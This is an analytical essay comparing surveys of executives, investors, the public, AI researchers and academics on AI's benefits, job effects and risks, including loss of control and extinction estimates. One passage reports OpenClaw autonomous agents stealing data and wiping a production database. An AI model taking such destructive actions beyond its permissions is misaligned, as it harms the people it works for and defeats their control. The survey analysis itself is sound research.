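The disagreement is mostly about how much good AI will do. If the main difference were that business leaders don't take the risks seriously, as is usually claimed, the groups should differ at least as much on the questions about harm as on the questions about benefit, and they don't. The safety question is broad, though. A respondent worried about leaked customer data and another worried about an AI system that nobody can switch off would both count as highly concerned, so two groups can give similar answers about safety while worrying about different things.

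In a September 2026 flash poll at a Yale School of Management event, 93% of the chief executives who responded also said AI safety threats were real. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, reports the figure, citing the Wall Street Journal. It can't be compared with the 42% who told Yale in 2023 that AI had the potential to destroy humanity, because a threat can be real without being nearly that severe. It is consistent with the Just Capital results, in which most executives expect AI to do more good than harm but about half are highly concerned about safety.

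The affect heuristic instead predicts that the groups that see the greatest benefit will see the least risk. Executives in the autumn fit this loosely, but investors didn't. They were much more optimistic than the public and, if anything, more worried about safety. The changes over time fit better, as concern about safety fell each time a group in the table became more optimistic and rose each time it became less so. However, there are only four such changes, and two coincide with a change of sample. Bad news could also lower optimism and raise concern directly, without the affect heuristic.

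### Two questions about jobs, two opposite gaps

Just Capital's employment figures are the clearest case of wording determining which group looks more worried. When asked in the autumn how AI would affect jobs, 48% of the public expected it to replace workers and eliminate many jobs, according to Just Capital's *New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting* (2026). Only 20% of executives expected replacement, according to Newsio's *AI’s potential excites executives and investors, but general public remains skeptical* (2025). Most executives (64%) thought AI would make workers more productive, compared with 23% of the public.

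In the same survey, though, 74% of executives and 57% of the public expected AI to have a negative effect on unemployment, so executives look more pessimistic than the public on this question but more optimistic on the other.

The questions added in January help explain this. Just Capital asked which outcome was most likely over the next two to three years. The answers included large-scale job losses across many industries, and fewer entry-level positions with higher skill requirements for the remaining roles. Executives chose the entry-level answer over large-scale job losses by 55% to 13%, and investors by 68% to 10%. Among the public, 30% chose each.

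Both answers mean fewer jobs for somebody. In January, 68% of executives, 78% of investors and 60% of the public gave one or the other, and in April the figures were 74%, 80% and 59%. Most people in all three groups therefore expect AI to shrink some part of the job market, though the public is, if anything, the least likely to expect this. However, the public expects the more severe outcome more often than the other two groups do.

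Just Capital attributes the difference to knowledge, describing executives and investors as "more informed audiences" who have reframed displacement as a change in skills. Perhaps. Executives do know their own hiring plans, and in January 54% said that significant job cuts weren't planned. But knowing that your own company has no plans for layoffs tells you little about the whole economy, and plans change. The share of executives reporting significant job cuts at their own organization was 9% in January and 19% in April. Over the same months, the share expecting large-scale losses in general rose from 13% to 22%, towards the public's view rather than away from it. (Both increases are small enough in samples of this size that chance could have produced much of them.)

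Unlike the other groups, executives also decide on layoffs. Their forecasts therefore partly reflect what they intend to do, and they have less reason to dread job cuts than people who may lose their jobs. This is a literal case of perceived control, though Just Capital did not design its job questions to measure it.

A fourth wave followed in July 2026, with 128 investors, 104 executives and 1,000 adults. Just Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern* (2026) says that predictions of large-scale job losses declined over the past year. This is hard to reconcile with the rise among both executives and investors between January and April. Either the predictions fell sharply by July, or the summary compares answers to different questions. In the autumn, 48% of the public expected AI to eliminate many jobs, and in January, 30% chose large-scale losses. That would look like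 a decline, but the wording had changed in between. In July, all three groups were again more concerned about safety than about American competitiveness.

### How much the groups worry about losing control

Among the dangers of AI, executives and the public differ most clearly on loss of control, which is also the closest to the risks that safety researchers emphasise. In the first wave, Just Capital asked respondents to rank five safety risks. Disinformation was among the top two for 65% of executives and 66% of investors, and malicious use for 49% and 64%. Only 21% of executives and 12% of investors ranked loss of control in their top two.

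For the public, Just Capital reports only that four of the five risks came out almost equal, with about 43% of people on average placing each in their top two. Each person chose two risks, so the five percentages must add up to about 200. Four risks at 43% make up 172, leaving about 28% for the fifth. Loss of control was therefore at about 43% if it was one of the four, or about 28% if it was the fifth. In either case, the public put it in their top two more often than executives did, and far more often than investors did.

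Just Capital concludes that the public sees all the risks as equally important, but the even spread in the averages could also come from people disagreeing about which risks matter. If half the public cared only about disinformation and malicious use, and the other half only about the next two risks on the list, the four averages would be equal even though nobody thought the four risks equally bad.

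A low rank also doesn't necessarily mean low concern, because the ranking measures priorities. An executive who found all five risks alarming still had to put three of them below second place. An executive might also have ranked loss of control low because a company can do more about disinformation, or because a fraudster with a cloned voice had already cost the company money.

Loss of control fell notably in the January ranking. Just Capital suggests this may reflect "greater realism" about near-term risks compared with more abstract existential ones. Changes to the list could also explain the fall. The January list had seven risks instead of five, and four of them were new: inaccurate outputs, data security breaches, erosion of human oversight and poor data governance. When respondents pick two risks from seven instead of five, the average share drops from 40% to under 29% even if nobody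 changes their mind. Erosion of human oversight is also close enough in meaning to loss of control that some respondents may have chosen it instead.

By April, concern about loss of control and data breaches had risen again, although Just Capital still found that misinformation and malicious use were the top concerns in all three groups. The January and April figures are the better pair for judging a trend, and they don't support the idea that people were becoming more realistic and less worried.

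### Why investors' concern fell and rose again

Investors' concern about safety went from 62% to 50% and back to 62% within about seven months. Just Capital put the January fall down to growing confidence in AI, helped by the strong performance of AI-linked shares and signs of higher productivity. For the rise, Just Capital points to three events between January and April:

- Anthropic's release of its model Mythos on April 7, which the report describes as a model that Anthropic itself deemed too dangerous to release.
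- The spread of OpenClaw, a set of open-source autonomous agents, with documented cases of stolen data and a wiped production database.
- The Citrini memo, a widely read and speculative note to investors about what AI could do to the wider economy.

The timing fits the rise, since the investors answered between April 21 and 24, two weeks after the Mythos announcement. The memo also targeted investors, which could help explain why their views changed and why executives' overall optimism stayed at 90%. But nobody asked the investors what had changed their minds or whether they had heard of any of the three, so the explanation rests only on the order of events.

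The fall is even harder to explain, because the people changed too. The first investors had opted into a survey before attending a conference run by the Robin Hood Foundation, a charity. The later ones were investment professionals supplied by NewtonX, a market research company. Just Capital warns against treating the two groups as statistically equivalent. If people who attend a charity's conference worry more about social harm than other investors do, the January fall could be due entirely to the change of source. The April figure of 62% would then match the first one without investors having returned to an earlier view, since it came from a different population.

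A third possibility is that the 12-point change was due to chance, which is slightly too small a change to rule that out in samples of 100. Two larger changes are unlikely to be sampling accidents. Between January and April, with NewtonX supplying both samples, the share of investors highly concerned about social stability rose from 38% to 55%, and the share calling AI a net positive fell from 94% to 76%. Investors probably did become more worried in early 2026, most clearly about AI's effects on jobs, wages and inequality. Of the three events, the Citrini memo fits that pattern best. Just Capital also notes elsewhere in the same report that companies which had rushed into AI were facing rising costs and uncertain returns, which fits the pattern too.

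### Does money explain the difference?

The most obvious alternative to the psychological explanations is that executives like AI because they stand to profit from it. People who expect to gain from a technology may look harder for its benefits and hear about them more often.

Some of the results fit the idea that people are more optimistic about AI when they expect to gain from it. In the autumn, executives were the most optimistic group, followed by investors and then the public. By April, 98% of executives expected AI to benefit their own company. The public mostly thinks the gains go to other people. When Just Capital asked in April which groups benefit from companies' use of AI, 72% of the public named shareholders, 42% communities, 32% workers and 30% the environment. In January, 56% said that AI did workers more harm than good. People with these views have a reason to be unenthusiastic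 about AI even if they find it no more dangerous than executives do, which matches the wide gap over benefits and the narrow one over dangers.

There are also signs that financial interest shapes opinions of AI within the public. In a monthly survey published alongside Just Capital's *Americans’ Views on Business 2026* (2026), people gave investment gains as one reason for feeling positive about AI. One man with a lower income said that his retirement savings were doing well and that AI was driving the market. Just Capital also quotes another study, in which only 34% of people with incomes below $50,000 thought AI would make their lives better, compared with 44% to 48% in higher income groups. Income is correlated with education and type of work, so this difference doesn't prove a financial motive. And in August 2026 Just Capital found that most Americans weren't aware of AI having any effect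 on their investments or savings, which limits how much such an effect can shape their opinions.

The main problem for this explanation is that investors, who have as clear a financial interest in AI as anyone, were the group most concerned about safety and social stability in the autumn. In April, 82% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on unemployment, compared with about 58% of the public. They were also more pessimistic than the public about the environment (57% compared with 35%), and 78% expected a negative effect on social division and inequality. Their overall optimism, at 76%, was no longer distinguishable from that of the screened public.

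Their views on how to divide the profits from AI also differ from what self-interest would suggest. Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* (2026) reports that 67% of investors and 63% of the public thought these profits should go back into the workforce. Executives preferred research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders (54%). Only 46% of investors ranked shareholder returns among their top three priorities, even though seeking those returns is their job.

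Some of these answers probably reflect a wish to look good. Answering a question about sharing profits doesn't commit respondents to sharing them, and they may have known that Just Capital promotes responsible business. But it is not obvious why the wish to look good would affect investors so much more than executives.

A better version of the financial explanation considers what each group owns. An executive's pay and job depend mostly on one company, while a large investor usually holds shares in many. If one company uses AI in a way that harms the others, or the economy they all depend on, its executive may gain while the investor loses. On this view, a financial stake makes people pay attention to threats to their own returns, which for investors include social disruption. Martin Whittaker, Just Capital's chief executive, made a related point in Semafor's *Investors vs. the public* (2025),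 saying that investors were giving business leaders "permission to focus on safety and social stability". The portfolio argument would also explain why investors wanted stricter oversight of AI than the public did in January, but not why executives did too.

A competing explanation for the executives' optimism is that AI may have benefited them in ways other than money. In January, about 90% of executives told Just Capital that AI had improved their productivity, compared with 52% of workers. For job satisfaction, the figures were 61% of executives and 42% of workers. Simply having noticed AI's effects doesn't explain much of the optimism, however. In the same survey, 39% of the public said that AI was already having a significant impact on society, compared with 31% of executives and 19% of investors.

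Executives earn more from AI, use it in more agreeable ways and have more say over it than most workers do, so comparing three group averages can't show how much each difference matters. Separating their effects would take a survey of executives who use AI equally but stand to gain different amounts from it, for example because some hold a lot of stock in companies that sell it and others hold none. My guess is that money explains a good part of the gap over benefits and little of the differences over safety, but the investors' results are the only real evidence for the claim about safety.

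### Adding academics to the comparison

A comparison with academics needs a different survey. The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2026 includes both business and academic respondents, who judge the same list of global risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", over two years and over ten. It allows a more direct comparison between the two groups than Just Capital's series does, but its results can't simply fill the missing column in the tables above.

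The report ranks risks against each other, so if academics placed AI lower than business respondents did, they might be less worried about AI, or equally worried about AI and more worried about war or the climate. Ranks also don't show how far apart two neighbouring risks are. Just Capital's ten-point scale avoids both problems because respondents can rate every item highly. The report has separate lists for the next two years and the next ten. A company that plans a few years ahead has more reason to attend to the two-year list, so a gap that appeared only in the ten-year list would suggest that the groups disagree about the future of AI rather than its present state.

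Academics and AI researchers are different groups. An economist or climate scientist at a university may know no more about AI than a chief executive, while many AI researchers work for companies and have a financial stake. Just Capital could learn a good deal about how AI researchers' views compare with those of the other groups by including 100 of them in its next survey wave, keeping the safety question unchanged and adding a separate rating for loss of control.

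## AI researchers asked about extinction and asked what worries them most

Two large surveys of AI researchers (people in universities or companies who publish research on AI) produced results that seem contradictory because they asked different questions. One asked about the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similar, and the typical researcher put it at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The other asked researchers about their main worry, and only about 3% named existential risk, which means the risk of extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The same researchers could have given both sets of answers.

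### Asking for a probability

The research organization AI Impacts ran the first survey in October 2023. It emailed about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, offered them $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

Each respondent received one of three questions, picked at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

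| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on how the question was worded, 41% to 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

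The estimates in the two rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction (somebody could also use it to build a weapon), so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who read about losing control gave higher estimates, and chance is an unlikely explanation with samples of this size. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%.

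Grace and colleagues also asked every respondent to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, lower than the means in the table. It should have been at least as high, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction, and assuming such powerful machines should make that outcome more likely. The mean was probably lower because respondents had to divide a fixed total among five outcomes.

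Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which question format had a much larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when the question gave examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, posted in October 2025, that researchers have observed this effect only once. Somebody whose real estimate is one in a million would also more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair defence of the median, but it doesn't show that a researcher who writes 5% has a settled estimate, and the differences between wordings suggest that many don't.

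Most of these researchers seem to have considered an AI catastrophe too likely to ignore. At least 64% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above zero. By comparison, 42% of the chief executives in the Yale poll thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years, but the researchers had no time limit.

These figures are now out of date. The median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in the first survey in 2016, but AI has changed a great deal since October 2023. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and still described the results as "coming soon" a year later. Manifold's prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) extended its deadline in March 2026 because the results had still not appeared.

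Some evidence suggests that researchers have become more worried since then. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that leading AI researchers publicly backed a colleague's warning about extinction in September 2026. These prominent researchers may not be typical, but a newer survey also suggests greater concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said that faster progress would. That question did not include stopping as an option, so the two results can't be compared precisely.

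### Asking for one worry

A team at University College London (UCL) thought that asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), they sent survey invitations to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries, about three-quarters of them from people who worked in universities or research organizations.

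One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered it in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. The published shares add up to about 137%, so many answers mentioned more than one worry, even though the question was about only one. The table gives the four most common categories and the five closest to AI escaping human control or becoming dangerously powerful.

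| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (making AI follow human values or instructions) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk, which they round to 3%, as a corrective to the attention long-term dangers receive. Karanam, a member of the team, went further in the title of an article about the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

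The survey question can't support that conclusion. A researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction, and is almost certain that AI will flood elections with false information, might well write "misinformation", and so might one who thinks extinction is impossible. The 3.4% are the people who put existential risk first, or at least mentioned it when asked for a single worry. The figure doesn't measure how many of the others consider it possible.

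Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, and they also put misinformation and misuse near the top of their concerns, much as the UCL sample did. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control people each reached 73%.

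In the same survey, 54% called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

The UCL figure of 3% also depends on how the team divided answers into categories. O'Donovan and colleagues combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into a cluster that covers nearly 25% of answers. If we combine the last five categories in the table in the same way, they cover up to 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one of them. Not all of those answers were about catastrophe. One example in the "advanced AI" category only calls artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) the most interesting topic. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgment and writes that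 the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

In the AI Impacts survey, about one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. If researchers like these are the ones who would name runaway AI as their main worry, the two surveys roughly agree. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so this is only a guess.

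Asking researchers for the probability of extinction prompts them to think about it, whereas the UCL question was open and let them think of their own answers. Those answers are therefore good evidence that extinction wasn't the first danger of AI that came to mind for most researchers in mid-2024.

The researchers' main worries depended partly on what they expected from AI. Just over half of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. About 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%). Some of the disagreement among researchers is therefore about what AI will become, and can be explained without dread or cultural worldview.

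### Researchers and the British public

UCL also took some questions from surveys of the British public, mainly a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Only 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

The gap is real but a little smaller than the first pair of figures suggests. About 15% of the public chose neither side, compared with 4% of researchers. Leaving those people out gives 91% for researchers and 67% for the public, a gap of 24 points instead of 30. The 87% also combines researchers who think AI does more good than harm with others who think the two are about equal.

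The two groups agreed more about specific harms. Given a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. The public's next concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was people having less contact with each other. But fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

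Just Capital found the same pattern when it compared American executives with the public. AI researchers therefore seem closer to executives than to the public in how they weigh AI's overall benefits and harms. This fits poorly with the usual picture of worried researchers and relaxed business leaders. The comparison is loose, since the researchers UCL surveyed came from all over the world and answered a year after the British public did. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between British researchers and the rest on any major issue.

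Many researchers who are optimistic about AI also see danger in it. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Bao and colleagues, of 2,352 AI scientists. About 41% of them saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The affect heuristic seems to fit AI researchers poorly, perhaps because people who have studied a technology for years rely less on a general feeling about it.

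### Universities and companies

Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% for extinction among both company and university researchers, and Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk. Neither result shows the difference we would expect if responsibility for a risk makes experts play it down, as Sjöberg found with nuclear engineers. Company researchers, who also have more money at stake, would then be calmer about catastrophe than university researchers.

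Company researchers were somewhat more hopeful than university researchers about good outcomes. Their median probability was 12.75% for an extremely good long-run outcome, compared with 10% in universities, and 30% for one that is good on balance, compared with 25%. In the UCL survey, they were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This matches Just Capital's findings among executives and investors, whose financial interest seemed to affect their hopes more than their fears.

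Neither result rules out a difference over extinction. People tend to answer in round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5% even if many more members of one group answered 30%. Also, most company researchers don't build the most powerful systems, and responsibility for an AI catastrophe would fall mainly on the people who do.

Company researchers named hype (7% compared with 4%) and jobs (9% compared with 7%) more often than other researchers did. Almost none named environmental harm, compared with 2% in universities. The differences over hype and the environment are too large to put down to chance. The difference over jobs may be chance, because the UCL team tested many categories and a few small differences would appear even if the groups were identical.

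### Who answered

Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI Impacts treated researchers as though their expertise let them see the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

The complaint about forecasting is partly right. Grace and colleagues warn that AI experts aren't forecasting experts, and the three wordings in their survey support this warning. But they also asked about other risks and published the full spread of answers, so the charge of hiding variety fits the news coverage better than the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines in January 2024 to the effect that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording omits disempowerment, which the survey question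 also covered. Grace concedes that such a summary can mislead, since some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction.

Grace also argues that even unreliable guesses have a use. The survey showed that some people working in AI worry about extinction, though people had often assumed that none did.

A more serious doubt about both surveys is that worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. In the AI Impacts survey, about 40% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the results, calculated that if people with that view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be only about 20%.

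AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias was smaller. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, though they had no obvious reason to take part out of concern.

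The last point is a strong defence of the median, but not of the mean or of the share giving high estimates. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, so having too many of them would still raise both. (A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), looks at how such estimates relate to knowledge of safety concepts.)

A self-selected audience can give very different estimates from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard a version of AI Impacts' first extinction question. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The Harvard survey had respondents choose a range instead of writing in a number, and it added the condition that AI development continues "unimpeded". These changes may account for some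 of the difference, but probably not most of it.

Grace criticizes the UCL survey for its low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3% (5,318 people) finished, and the analysis includes 4.3% (4,260). Of the people AI Impacts contacted, 15% started its survey and 14% finished. UCL didn't pay participants, which probably explains part of the difference.

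Grace also objected that UCL had excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and hadn't been open about whom it invited. The UCL paper, published five months later, largely answers both points. The team says it picked invitees at random from people who had written papers in four AI categories, and kept only those who had ticked "yes" on a consent form. The paper doesn't report any attempt to measure how nonrespondents differ from respondents, although it acknowledges that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that Bao and colleagues had a similar response rate of 8%.

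A low response rate makes bias possible but doesn't show its direction. People with a grievance against technology companies, or people who worry about extinction, might have been keener to answer the UCL survey.

### Practitioners, with engineers among them

Participants in both surveys were chosen because they had written papers, so the results are weak evidence about engineers who don't publish. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) tried to reach both kinds of practitioner. In 2025 they collected 336 responses from 69 academics, 33 people in the AI industry and 234 members of the public. They excluded practitioners whose self-rated knowledge of AI was too low, and the final sample had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public.

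| View | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is negative now | 46% | 83% |
| It will be negative over the long term | 51% | 77% |
| AI has no net benefit in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |
| Companies should be able to train AI on public data without explicit consent | 31% | 4% |

Practitioners were more positive than the public, and the gaps are too large to be sampling error. Both groups saw the reliability of information as the area AI harms most, so here too they agreed more about the dangers than about the benefits.

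Nearly half of Loakman and Lin's practitioners considered AI's effect on society negative, while only 9% of the researchers in UCL's survey thought its risks outweigh its benefits. Their public sample was also far gloomier than the one in the ONS survey. The questions differed, but recruitment probably explains more of the gap. Loakman and Lin found participants through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, and asked them to share the link. They note that 33% of their practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a larger Pew Research Center survey.

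Loakman and Lin also pool academics with industry professionals, so their results can't be used to describe engineers. Of the 76 practitioners, 35 (46%) saw a negative effect and at most 33 worked in industry, so the 35 could include all of the industry professionals or none of them. The survey had no question about extinction or loss of control.

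## How academics and the public weigh risk against benefit in 71 AI scenarios

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked academics and the German public about 71 AI scenarios, including humans losing control of AI and AI destroying humanity. On average, the academics saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did. The groups disagreed much more about how likely those two catastrophes are than about how risky they are. The team, at RWTH Aachen University, published the final version of the study in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

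Each participant rated 15 scenarios picked at random from the 71. A scenario was a short statement about what AI will do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it. Brauner and colleagues call this last rating "value". They also asked about the risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they closely matched the answers about personal risk. All the questions had six-point scales without a midpoint, which the team converted to run from −100 to 100.

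| Average rating | Academics (119) | Public (1,100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 | 15.4 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | 20.5 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 | 15.7 |

All four gaps are too large to be explained by chance, but opinions varied far more within each group than between the groups. The paper's test statistics imply that group membership accounts for about 2% of the variation in perceived risk and 3% of the variation in perceived benefit. The averages also depend on which scenarios were included, and a list with more scenarios about crime and fewer about medicine would have made both groups look more pessimistic.

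The public sample roughly matched the German population in age, gender, social status and region. The academics were a convenience sample. The team contacted about 450 researchers, some from its own network and others from recent AI publications and conferences, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 in the analysis, 77 lived in Germany. The median academic had five years of experience with AI and five publications. The paper calls the group "AI experts", but only 57 described themselves as experts or recognized authorities, while the other 62 chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge".

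The academics were also 78% men, compared with 48% of the public. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, lists gender among the variables that can confound studies of perceived AI risk. Brauner and colleagues compared the two groups without adjusting for gender, so it may explain part of the gap between academics and the public.

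### How likely, and how bad

The next table gives rounded averages for some of the scenarios on which the groups differed most, and for a few that matter for other reasons. Each cell lists the academics' figure first.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| escapes human control | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
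| considers humans as a threat | −47 / −12 | 23 / 39 | −78 / −43 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 / 18 | 16 / 49 | −4 / −22 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 | −59 / −33 |
| helps criminals who misuse it | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −92 / −66 |
| supervises our behavior in public | 71 / 55 | 62 / 46 | −51 / −22 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 39 / −15 |
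| flies airplanes by itself | 45 / 25 | −13 / 37 | 44 / −7 |
| acts according to moral concepts | 11 / −32 | 6 / 34 | 46 / −14 |
| creates many jobs | 16 / −31 | −21 / 29 | 44 / −5 |
| is humorous | 44 / −18 | −60 / −23 | 32 / 10 |

Each person saw only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 25 academics rated each scenario. A gap between the groups on a single scenario has to reach roughly 25 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

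The two groups differ much more than that on how likely a loss of control is. The public's average rating was on the "will happen" side of the scale, and the academics' was on the other. But they gave similar ratings for how risky a loss of control would be and how bad they would find it, so they mostly disagree about whether it will happen.

The likelihood gap is even wider for the destruction of humanity, which the academics rated close to the bottom of the scale. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the AI Impacts survey, where the median estimate for extinction or something similar was 5%. That survey had no ten-year limit, and on the academics' six-point scale, somebody who thinks the chance is 5% might well choose the lowest option, as would somebody who thinks it is one in a million.

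Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than the academics about AI destroying humanity or seeing humans as a threat, but their table shows the academics were more negative on both, by more than 35 points. It is hard to believe that ordinary Germans mind human extinction only half as much as academics do. The public's average rating for the usefulness of humanity's destruction was −29, when one might expect something near −100. Participants came from a commercial panel and received about one euro for a survey that typically took ten minutes. The team removed those who rushed or failed an attention check, but some of the rest probably answered carelessly or stayed near the middle of the scale. If so, the public's feelings are stronger than its averages suggest.

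The academics gave the destruction of humanity a risk rating of 31, well below the 70 they gave to AI writing news on its own. They presumably rated extinction lower because they thought it very unlikely, not because they thought it less severe. The study let each participant decide how much weight to give probability and severity when rating risk. As Sjöberg pointed out, people who think mainly of severity give higher ratings.

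Academics rated some scenarios as riskier than the public did, including AI favoring certain groups of people, criminal misuse, surveillance and automated news. They were also far more likely to expect AI to favor certain groups. Each of these four gaps in risk ratings is small enough to be due to chance, and it is easy to find a pattern by picking scenarios after seeing the results. Still, AI systems were already causing these harms, and academics would have had more reason than most people to know about them. The public's concern about dramatic dangers doesn't seem to displace concern about ordinary ones, since the public rated criminal misuse as riskier than loss of control. In experiments at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi likewise found that people who saw apocalyptic warnings about AI remained aware of its present harms.

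A newer study is less reassuring about the dramatic dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said. Its 272 experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% that AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual. This doesn't show that academics have changed their minds, because the study asked different people a different question, and a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. But the Aachen ratings date from 2024 at the latest, and academics might not give the same ratings now.

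### What each group sees, and how it weighs it

Brauner and colleagues also compared how academics and the public weigh risks and benefits. They averaged each person's ratings over the 15 scenarios and, for each group, fitted an equation that predicts value (*V*) from perceived risk (*R*) and perceived benefit (*B*). All three run from −1 to 1, so a rating of 35 in the tables above becomes 0.35.

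Academics: *V* = −0.101 − 0.195*R* + 0.623*B*

Public: *V* = −0.036 − 0.361*R* + 0.703*B*

If two academics see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 0.1 higher, the equation predicts that that academic's value rating will be about 0.02 lower. For two members of the public, the difference would be about 0.04. Benefit counts roughly three times as much as risk among academics and twice as much among the public. The equation accounts for 55% of the variation in value ratings among academics and 82% among the public.

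It would be natural to conclude that academics like AI more because they give less weight to its risks. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests otherwise. The public's average ratings were 0.347 for risk and −0.052 for benefit. Putting them into the academics' equation gives

*V* = −0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) ≈ −0.20,

which is the value rating the public actually gave. In other words, if the academics had seen the risks and benefits that the public sees, and had gone on weighing them in their own way, they would have disliked AI just as much. The reverse calculation agrees. Putting the academics' averages into the public's equation gives a value of about 0.00, slightly higher than the −0.04 the academics gave. The gap in value comes from what each group sees when it looks at AI, and hardly at all from how it weighs what it sees.

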